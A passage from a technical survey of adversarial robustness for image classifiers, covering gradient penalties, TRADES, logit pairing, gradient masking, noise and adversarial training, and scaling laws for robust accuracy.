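| Perturbations computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The fourth row best explains the original result. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations for a network that averaged the layers' scores, then used them on the real defence. They should have failed if CrossMax had made the network robust, but they worked better than perturbations computed for the defence itself, so CrossMax had mainly been hiding the gradient. The small remaining accuracy may reflect real robustness, since an ordinarily trained network usually has none at this perturbation budget, or a better attack may remove it.

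Fort found a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The corrected version saves the attacked images and uses a separate program to check the size of the perturbations and test the images on the original defence. The result also weakens the case for judging a defence's robustness by whether it produces recognisable images, since this one does and still fails on most attacked photographs.

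### Comparing structures under equal training

The effect of a network's structure is hard to isolate because new designs usually come with new losses, more data or longer training. Certified networks offer one of the closer comparisons. Hu and colleagues list results from Lai and colleagues for seven ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant, all trained on CIFAR-10 plus generated images. Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Adding the generated images had raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points, about four times the difference between the best and worst structures. Without generated images, BRONet and a LipNeXt of similar size differed by 0.6 points at 36/255 and 3.4 points at 108/255, and part of that difference may come from their different losses.

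The three-point gain from feature denoising is about as large. It is also fairly believable, because both networks were trained adversarially and the attack ran for up to 2,000 steps through a block with ordinary gradients.

Hou and colleagues report a larger gain. Their third mode, on a ResNet-18, reached 52.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 42.14% for standard adversarial training and 46.90% for the best of the other methods they tested. Clean accuracy was almost the same as with standard adversarial training. The training was not quite equal, since the new layers started from an already trained network. A gain of ten points is also surprising against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, where a median should help least. They report no attack designed for the new layer, such as the obvious one of computing perturbations through the ordinary weighted sum and then transferring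 them, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax. Until someone tries this, the ten-point gain is best treated as an upper estimate.

Preble and colleagues found that structured noise did worse than adversarial training. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 57% with full-covariance noise and 74% with adversarial training. They did not test the two together. Fort and Lakshminarayanan added adversarial training to their ensemble and reported even higher robustness, but they did not release those models or the training code, so Zhang and colleagues could attack only the version without adversarial training.

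## Penalties that shape the representation during training

Designers can also add a term to the training loss that penalises sensitivity, without changing the network's structure. Some of these penalties need only clean images or random noise. Others require an attack at every training step, so they are refinements of adversarial training and share its heavy computation and its dependence on a chosen norm and maximum perturbation size.

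### Gradient and Jacobian penalties

For a small perturbation, the change in the loss $\ell$ depends mainly on its gradient at the clean input:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x).$$

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget gets the largest predicted increase by moving every pixel in the direction of the gradient's sign, which raises the loss by $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1$. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the increase is $\epsilon$ times the gradient's $\ell_2$ norm. A gradient penalty adds this quantity to the training loss:

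$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1.$$

The training algorithm computes the gradient at the clean image and changes the weights to shrink it. It never searches for a perturbation.

If the gradient has an $\ell_1$ norm of 20 and the budget is 8/255, the predicted rise in the loss is about 0.63. For cross-entropy loss, this would reduce the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.48, for example. But the prediction assumes that the gradient stays constant as the image changes. If the loss also curves upwards, moving every pixel by $s$ in the worst direction might raise it by $20s + \tfrac{1}{2}cs^2$. With $c = 4{,}000$, the second term adds 1.97 at the full budget, so the total rise is 2.60 and the probability falls to 0.07. The loss would still rise by 1.97 if the gradient at the clean image were zero.

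Cross-entropy creates curvature like this when a network is confident. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, so that its score leads the other class's by 6.9. If the lead's gradient has an $\ell_1$ norm of 250, the attack reduces the lead by 7.8 and flips the prediction. But cross-entropy is almost flat at that point, so the loss gradient has a norm of only 0.25, and the rise in loss predicted from it is 0.008.

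A Jacobian penalty acts on the class scores instead. It adds $\lambda\|J\|_F^2$ to the loss, where $J$ contains the derivative of every class score with respect to every pixel and $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. The loss gradient equals $J^\top(p - y)$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. This gradient vanishes as $p$ approaches $y$, but $J$ does not. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes the computation a Jacobian penalty requires as substantial.

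Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, worked out when a small gradient is enough. Let $\ell(x)$ now be the highest wrong score minus the correct one, so that the network is right when $\ell(x) < 0$, and let $\omega(\epsilon)$ be the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget. No perturbation smaller than $\epsilon$ can change the answer if

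$$\frac{-\ell(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_*} \ge \epsilon,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm that matches the attack, such as $\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Dividing all the scores by ten makes the gradient ten times smaller, but it also makes the lead ten times smaller, so the network is no safer. A useful penalty has to keep the lead large and the curvature small as well. Nobody can compute $\omega(\epsilon)$ exactly for a large network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling, and their bound is not a certificate.

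### Gradient penalties under strong attack

Early results were poor. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) tested an older gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 and found 95.34% accuracy on clean images but 0% under a 20-step PGD attack.

Finlay and Oberman did better with a penalty that also measures the loss a short distance $h$ away. Let $u$ be the gradient's direction, scaled to length one. The penalty is the squared average slope between the two points,

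$$\frac{1}{h^2}\big[\ell(x) - \ell(x + hu)\big]^2,$$

which is close to the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient when $h$ is small. This is cheaper than differentiating the gradient itself. It also penalises some curvature, since a loss that bends upwards between $x$ and $x + hu$ has a steeper average slope. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_1$ version of the penalty gave 91.0% clean accuracy and 41.3% under the best of four attacks at 8/255. Adversarial training gave 83.7% and 54.0%, but took 12.1 hours instead of 5.2. On ImageNet, where they used the $\ell_2$ version, the correct class was among the network's top five answers for only about 4% of attacked images at the same budget.

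Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, traced much of the earlier failure to the activation function. They trained a Swin Transformer, an image network with smooth activations, on clean ImageNet photographs with an $\ell_1$ gradient penalty. It reached 77.8% clean accuracy and 51.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Adversarial training with three-step PGD reached 77.2% and 56.1%, but each batch took about 1.6 times as long. They then trained ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their activation function.

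| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU (smooth) | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU (smooth) | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, and its gradient jumps at the borders. The gradient at one image therefore gives no information about the next region, and the penalty doesn't show gradient descent where the borders are. Finlay and Oberman's networks also used ReLU, but this may have affected them less because their penalty compares the loss at two separate points.

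The robustness seems real. Doubling the number of attack steps lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were less effective than direct attacks. The method also worked on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 39.6%, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was higher, at 77.7% against 69.8%.

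Curvature probably explains part of the remaining gap. The two Swin networks had almost the same gradient norm and curvature at clean images, but a short distance along the attack direction, both measures rose faster in the network trained only on clean images. A larger penalty weight raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76%. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to adversarial images instead, the network reached 56.5%, barely more than it did with adversarial training alone.

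They also tried penalizing the gradient's direction without limiting its size. This penalty favors gradients concentrated on object edges, as in robust networks, and it gave 35.0% robust accuracy. *DeepDefense* (2025) uses a related criterion at every layer, aligning the loss gradient with the layer's input. A perturbation perpendicular to the input then has no first-order effect on the loss. But an $\ell_\infty$ attacker isn't limited to perpendicular perturbations. If the gradient is $cx$, the attacker can still raise the loss by about $\epsilon|c|\,\|x\|_1$, so alignment without a small gradient protects against only some directions.

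Recent work has looked for penalties that need less computation and has studied their drawbacks. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises changes in the prediction along directions computed from the network's linear pieces, using one forward and one backward pass per step. Like other local penalties, it has difficulty with PGD, because the expansion describes only the linear region around the input and PGD can cross into others. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) proves that in kernel ridge regression, a simpler method of fitting data, a stronger gradient penalty always reduces the model's capacity to fit its training set. In linear regression, the gradient penalty amounts to an ordinary penalty on large weights. These results suggest why a strong gradient penalty usually lowers clean accuracy in neural networks.

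### Small Gaussian noise as a weak gradient penalty

Training on slightly noisy images has a similar effect to a gradient penalty. Let $\xi$ be noise with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. When we average the loss over the noise, the first-order term cancels and the curvature term remains:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\ell(x+\xi)] \approx \ell(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma\,\nabla_x^2 \ell(x)\right).$$

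Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, showed that for cross-entropy and a nearly optimal classifier, the average of this term over the data is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x \ell(x)^\top\, \Sigma\, \nabla_x \ell(x)\right].$$

If the noise is equally strong in all directions, with standard deviation $\sigma$, this is $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}$ times the average squared $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient. Noise training therefore penalises large gradients, as gradient penalties do, but very weakly. If the earlier gradient with an $\ell_1$ norm of 20 is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, its $\ell_2$ norm is 0.36. With $\sigma = 8/255$, the noise adds about 0.00006 to the loss, while the worst perturbation of the same size per pixel adds 0.63, nearly 10,000 times as much. Stronger noise would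 add more, but the approximation holds only for small noise.

Zhang and colleagues tested a method that penalises changes in the output under Gaussian noise, and its accuracy fell to 0.15% under PGD attack.

Roth and colleagues instead estimated $\Sigma$ from adversarial perturbations, so that the penalty is strongest in the directions attacks use. The one-step attack and PGD gave almost identical covariances, so a defender may not need to know which algorithm an attacker will use. On perturbations whose values were correlated over long distances in the image, they reported accuracy more than 25% higher than with unstructured penalties. But they sampled those perturbations at random, so the result does not show robustness to an attacker who searches for the worst one.

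### TRADES and the boundary error

Zhang and colleagues' own method, TRADES, penalises the change in a network's output under attack. It starts from a decomposition of robust error, the share of inputs that the network misclassifies somewhere within the budget:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the error on clean inputs. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a decision boundary. Lowering one can raise the other. Suppose the true label alternates between 0 and 1 along a line, in intervals of length $\epsilon$. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but every point is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts 1 has a robust error of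 only 50%.

These errors are counts, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly, so TRADES replaces them with smooth losses:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities move under attack. The inner search resembles PGD, but it maximises the divergence and does not use the true label. It has to start from a slightly shifted image, because the divergence is at its minimum at $\delta = 0$, where its gradient is zero.

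The factor $1/\lambda$ controls the trade-off. These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031.

| $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

A larger network with $1/\lambda = 6$ reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy, and 1,000 steps of PGD lowered its robust accuracy only to 56.43%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under the 20-step attack. Compared with that network, TRADES increased the natural error from 12.7% to 15.1% but cut the measured boundary error from 40.3% to 28.3%. This is one of the largest gains from any penalty added to adversarial training, though PGD misses some adversarial examples, so the true boundary errors are higher.

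TRADES can also mask gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. One run had 24.4% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack, so choosing the run with the higher PGD accuracy would have selected the less robust network. The gradient-free Square Attack alone reduced the second run's accuracy to 12.2%, well below its accuracy under PGD, which is a standard sign of gradient masking.

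With $1/\lambda = 3$, seven of ten runs showed this pattern at a batch size of 256, and none did at 512. With $1/\lambda = 1$, all ten runs showed it at every batch size tested. Li and colleagues argue that training can reduce the divergence term either by making the outputs stable or by making the search for $\delta$ fail. They suggest monitoring how well the attack converges and adding Gaussian noise to the images when it stops converging.

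### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing looks very similar to TRADES. It trains on

$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(z(x),\, z(x+\delta^\star)\big), \qquad \delta^\star = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \ell(x+\delta, y),$$

where $D$ is a distance between the two vectors of class scores. Its designers claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255 against attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class. They put ordinary adversarial training at 1.5%.

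In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released network with standard PGD, using up to 1,000 steps instead of the original code's 20. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. The defence had made the loss surface bumpier, so the search took longer, but adversarial examples still existed. The defence's designers accepted the result but said their published figures came from other, unreleased networks.

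A network can reduce the pairing term by shrinking its scores, without moving any decision boundary, because scaling all the scores by $\gamma$ scales the squared distance between them by $\gamma^2$. For this reason, *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) analyses logit pairing as partly a penalty on the size of the scores. TRADES is less prone to a mismatch between attack and penalty, because its inner search maximises the same divergence that training then reduces.

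Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested two related penalties that take less computation because they need no adversarial examples. Logit squeezing penalises large scores, and clean logit pairing pulls together the scores of randomly paired images. On MNIST, models trained with these penalties had 70.6% and 62.4% accuracy respectively under PGD with default settings, but 5.0% and 4.1% when PGD used more and larger steps and 10,000 restarts.

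Adversarial logit pairing did better when Mosbach and colleagues trained networks with it from scratch on the smaller datasets. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 88.9% for logit pairing with a clean cross-entropy term and 88.0% for adversarial training. Adding the penalty to full adversarial training lowered robust accuracy to 85.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the same combination raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%.

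### Penalties on hidden features

The same idea can apply inside the network. Invariant representation learning, as Salazar, Liang and colleagues, in *Invariant representation learning for robust deep networks*, formulate it, trains on a clean input $x$ and a noisy copy $\tilde x$ together:

$$\alpha\,\ell(x,y) + \beta\,\ell(\tilde x,y) + \gamma\sum_l \gamma_l\, d\big(a_l(x), a_l(\tilde x)\big).$$

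Here $a_l$ is the vector of activations at layer $l$. The distance $d$ combines the squared $\ell_2$ distance with the negative cosine similarity, so minimizing it brings the two vectors closer in both length and direction. For small noise, the last term is approximately a Jacobian penalty on each chosen layer.

On CIFAR-10, training with random noise in brightness, contrast and colour made the network's representation invariant to that noise and reduced its error from 5.43% to 4.46%. It also made the network more sensitive to adversarial changes, raising its error under a one-step attack from 40.62% to 48.43%.

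Salazar and colleagues also used adversarial examples as the noisy copies. Adding the distance term to this training reduced the error under the smaller attack from 5.04% to 4.63% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.06% to 20.26% on CIFAR-100, but raised the error under the larger attack on CIFAR-100 from 80.40% to 88.63%. Even the small gains are doubtful, because Salazar and colleagues tested only the one-step attack. Their adversarially trained networks made fewer errors on attacked images than on clean ones, which suggests that the networks had adapted to that attack.

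A loss that only pulls representations together is at its lowest when every image has the same representation. The classification loss prevents a complete collapse, but designers often add an exclusion term that pushes different images or classes apart. A common contrastive form is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(h(x)^\top h(x+\delta)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(h(x)^\top h(x_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where the sum runs over the attacked copy and other images, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest ones. The numerator aligns an image with its attacked copy, and the denominator separates it from the rest. Xing and colleagues' analysis of contrastive pre-training suggests that the separation matters more, since purification came almost entirely from pairs of different images.

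*THAT* (2021) uses a contrastive loss to fix a weakness of TRADES. The KL term in TRADES sums over all classes, and when there are many, the classes with almost no probability contribute most of the sum. The contrastive loss uses inner products of feature vectors, so it depends mainly on the largest features.

Another option is to split the representation into a robust part $r$ and a non-robust part $n$. A simple loss for this is

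$$\ell\big(W_r\, r(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \ell\big(W_n\, n(x+\delta),\, k\big) + \mu\,\|\mathrm{Cov}(r, n)\|_F^2,$$

where $k$ is the wrong class that the attack produced. The first term teaches $r$ to give the right answer under attack, and the second gives the attack's effects somewhere else to go. The last term discourages the two parts from carrying the same information, although zero covariance rules out only linear relationships. At test time, the classifier uses $r$ alone.

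The first term is adversarial training, so any gain over it must come from the other two terms moving brittle features out of $r$. The split also depends on the attack used in training, so a defender who does not know the attack norm cannot be sure that $r$ contains the right features.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck needs no adversarial examples and no perturbation set. It asks for a representation $Z$ that keeps information about the label $Y$ and discards the rest of the input $X$:

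$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. A larger $\beta$ forces more compression. Ideally, this compression also discards adversarial noise, which leaves the true label unchanged.

Neither quantity is easy to compute for a deep network. In the usual approximation, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate and draws $z_j$ from that Gaussian. The training loss is then

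$$\mathrm{CE} + \beta \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

The penalty is zero when $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every input, and the coordinate then carries no information. If a perturbation moves $\mu_j$ by much less than $\sigma_j$, the clean and attacked representations overlap heavily, and the later layers have learned to give the same output across that range. This suggests some robustness, but sampling the representation also makes the network random, so a fair test has to average gradients over many draws.

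The basic argument has a gap, because brittle features carry information about the label. In the earlier example with two Gaussian coordinates, the best classifier used the score $x_1 + 40x_2$. This score contains all the information the input has about the label, so an ideal bottleneck would keep only that number. Its average is 5 for one class and −5 for the other, but shifting $x_2$ by 0.2 changes it by 8, so perfect compression produces the same fragile classifier.

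A representation can also carry little information about the input and still be sensitive to small changes in it. The predicted label of a ten-class network carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about the image, yet an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 0% robust accuracy. Low mutual information doesn't prevent this because it is an average over natural inputs, and an attacker chooses unnatural ones.

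The robust networks that Gorton and Lewis and Elimadi studied used fewer features than ordinary ones, but training against attacks determined which features they dropped. When Stevinson and colleagues instead forced compression by narrowing a layer, the features overlapped more and the networks became easier to attack.

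## What the network is trained on

A defender can change the training images instead of adding a penalty to the loss. The options range from random noise, which adds almost no computation, to attacks in several norms at once, which can make each training step require more than ten times as much computation. The stronger options give much more robustness, but they require the defender to choose a norm and a budget in advance.

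### Random noise and ordinary augmentation

Networks trained on noisy images usually cope well with the same noise at test time. In *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.4 added to the inputs. The networks did well on test images with that much noise but lost accuracy on clean ones, since they had to fit the noise as well as the images. The paper's own method feeds random numbers into the network through extra trainable weights, so training can reduce the noise where it does harm. Networks trained this way handled the noisy test images about as well and lost much less accuracy on clean ones.

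This does little against worst-case noise because, as in the earlier linear example, random noise barely moves an image in the direction an attacker would choose. To see how little, suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at an $\ell_2$ distance $r$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ pixel values has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only $\sigma$, so the chance of an error is

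$$\Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then $r = 2.33\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ on a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has length 5.5 but the boundary is only 0.23 away. An attacker who heads straight for the boundary may need to change each pixel value by just 0.004, or about one brightness level.

So noise training pushes the boundary outwards by a distance of order $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Pushing it out to 1.74, the length of a full $\ell_\infty$ perturbation at 8/255, would require a $\sigma$ of about 0.75. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would obscure most photographs.

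Ordinary augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping, is instead meant to stop the network from memorising its training images. *Brain-like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks* (Toosi and Issa, 2023) compares ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in several ways.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
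| No augmentation | 64.4% | 28.1% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 75.4% | 52.3% |
| Extensive augmentation | 75.3% | 53.1% |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.25 | 39.4% | 36.0% |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.5 | 23.8% | 22.2% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ budget 4/255 | 62.8% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget 3 | 58.5% | 57.8% |

Augmentation nearly doubled accuracy under this attack, but the attack is tiny. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of an ImageNet input, changes each value by about a fifteenth of a brightness level. An $\ell_\infty$ attack at 4/255 can have an $\ell_2$ norm about sixty times as large.

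The noise-trained networks lost only a small share of their accuracy, but their accuracy on clean images was already low, probably in part because they were trained on noisy images. A network that classifies only the easiest images correctly will also tend to look stable, because those images are likely to lie far from the decision boundary.

### How noise changes the representation

Noise training and adversarial training have some of the same effects on the representation. Toosi and Issa showed each network short film clips and measured the angle between successive frame-to-frame changes in its representation. A smaller angle means the representation follows a straighter path. Compared with the angle in the raw pixels, the average over the eleven clips was about 4 degrees larger for an ordinary ResNet-50, about 14 degrees smaller for a network trained with noise at level 0.5, and 16 degrees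 smaller for one trained adversarially with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.

Both kinds of training also made it easier to reconstruct the missing frames of a clip by interpolating between the representations of its first and last frames. But the two may straighten the path in different ways. With noise training, clips whose frames were close together in pixel space became slightly straighter than others, while with adversarial training this correlation was absent or reversed. Straightness is a poor proxy for robustness, since a network with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex resisted attacks without straightening the clips in its later layers.

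In *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Panda and Roy (2018) studied which directions attacks use by finding the principal components of a ResNet-18's first-layer activations on CIFAR-10. These are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Clean and attacked images had similar activations along the first ten components but differed along later ones, where natural images vary little. Gaussian noise added to the input is spread over every direction, so it gives the network little practice with any particular one.

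Panda and Roy therefore multiplied the training images by noise patterns that they trained together with the weights. The first 100 components then accounted for 90% of the variance in the layer, compared with 76% after ordinary training. Accuracy under a one-step attack at 8/255 rose from 50.6% to 62.5%, but this attack is too weak for the gain to show much robustness.

### Choosing the training attack

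Adversarial training searches for the harmful directions, and the designer has to decide how large a change to allow (the budget) and how hard to search. In Toosi and Issa's comparison, raising the $\ell_\infty$ training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 62.8% to 48.3%.

A weaker search for adversarial examples reduces clean accuracy less. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, retrained many published methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Standard adversarial training reached 84.3% clean accuracy and 44.4% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Friendly adversarial training, which uses milder adversarial examples, raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points to 87.7% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.3 points to 43.1%.

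The number of attack steps determines most of the computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A rough count gives the same figure. An ordinary step takes about three units of work: one to run the network forwards, one for the gradients passed back between layers and one for the gradients of the weights. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients, so it takes two units, and ten of them take 20. TRADES also needs one unit for the clean prediction and six to train on the clean and attacked images. The total is 27 units, nine times as many as in an ordinary step.

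One-step attacks take far less computation and can work well. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists 43.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a fast method from 2020, close to the 44.04% that one of Mądry and colleagues' networks kept under AutoAttack. But on harder problems, the faster methods can produce less robust networks. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report 26.2% for a fast version of adversarial training with a ResNet-50 and 35.0% for the standard version, though the training recipes may differ in other ways.

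One-step training can also collapse. The network learns to curve its loss surface so that a single gradient step lands on a harmless point, while harmful points remain elsewhere within the budget. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and it is a form of gradient masking produced by the training itself. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared a one-step method with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-100 at four increasing budgets. Under AutoAttack, the one-step method's accuracy was 22.7%, 14.6%, 10.3% and 0.0%, while PGD's was 23.8%, 15.6%, 10.9% and 4.1%. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem that one-step training can protect against every perturbation in the budget therefore doesn't carry over to deep networks at large budgets.

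Training with a strong attack can cause robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this in a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, then fell as training went on. The network was still improving on the attacked training images, so it was partly memorising them. Stopping early or training on more images avoids the worst of this.

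### Why robust learning needs more data

A simple calculation shows why a robust classifier needs more examples than an accurate one. Let each input be $x = y\theta + \text{noise}$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1. There are 3,072 coordinates, each $\theta_i$ is 0.2, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. A learner estimates $\theta$ by averaging $yx$ over $n$ examples, which gives

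$$\hat w = \theta + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,g,$$

where $g$ is random noise of the same strength. The classifier predicts the sign of $\hat w^\top x$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with budget $\epsilon$ reduces the score of the correct class by $\epsilon\|\hat w\|_1$.

With a single example, nearly every weight is mostly noise. The classifier still gets about 98.5% of clean inputs right because the errors largely cancel when it adds up 3,072 terms. But an attacker can match the sign of each wrong weight so that the errors all add up, which reduces accuracy to about 1% at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Robust accuracy therefore requires most of the individual weights to be right, not just their sum. Ten examples raise it to about 93%, and 25 raise it above 99%.

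A huge dataset is not enough to make a network robust if nothing in training rewards stability. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested networks trained in ordinary ways on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. The damage caused a SigLIP model trained on 22 billion images to make errors 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for a DINOv2 model trained on 142 million images. The models also differ in size and training method, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of data alone.

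CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers use diffusion models to make more. The diffusion model learns from the real images and produces new ones for each class, and the network is then adversarially trained on a mixture of real and generated images. In 2023, Zekai Wang and co-workers used 50 million generated images to train a network with 267 million parameters. It reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, and another group raised this to 71.07% by changing the architecture.

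Generated images help even though the generator was trained only on the original 50,000 images. One likely reason is that the classifier is rarely trained on the same image twice, so it has less chance to memorise it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on generated images alone, and it reached 71.7%. But the networks trained with extra images were also larger and trained for longer, so the rise from about 44% to 71% since Mądry and colleagues' network is not all due to data.

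### Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling

To test how far this approach can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They varied image quality by changing the number of denoising steps the generator used. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The FID was 35.5 with 5 steps and 1.8 with 20.

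They then fitted the TRADES loss under attack to a formula borrowed from work on language models. In slightly simplified notation, for $N$ parameters, $D$ images and an image quality of FID, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon'}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third remains no matter how large both become, and poor images make it larger. The fit also predicted the loss well on two sets of generated images not used for fitting.

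Training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs) is about $7822ND$, so the formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and number of images. With perfect images, the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.48 and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.52. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be about 3.0 times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large. With the worst images, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, because adding bad images helps little.

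By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute on more images, reached 71.59%. The largest run used more than $10^{21}$ FLOPs and reached 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy.

The law also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited compute. Getting close would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors. The prediction extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so the exact ceiling is uncertain. A second formula gave a similar limit on the loss, 0.52 instead of 0.48, but it used much of the same data and had nearly the same form. The evidence is more reliable that scaling up this recipe now takes a great deal of compute to gain a few points.

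To see whether people would do better, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%. With GPT-4's help, they judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of these, the attack had created a convincing picture of something else. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

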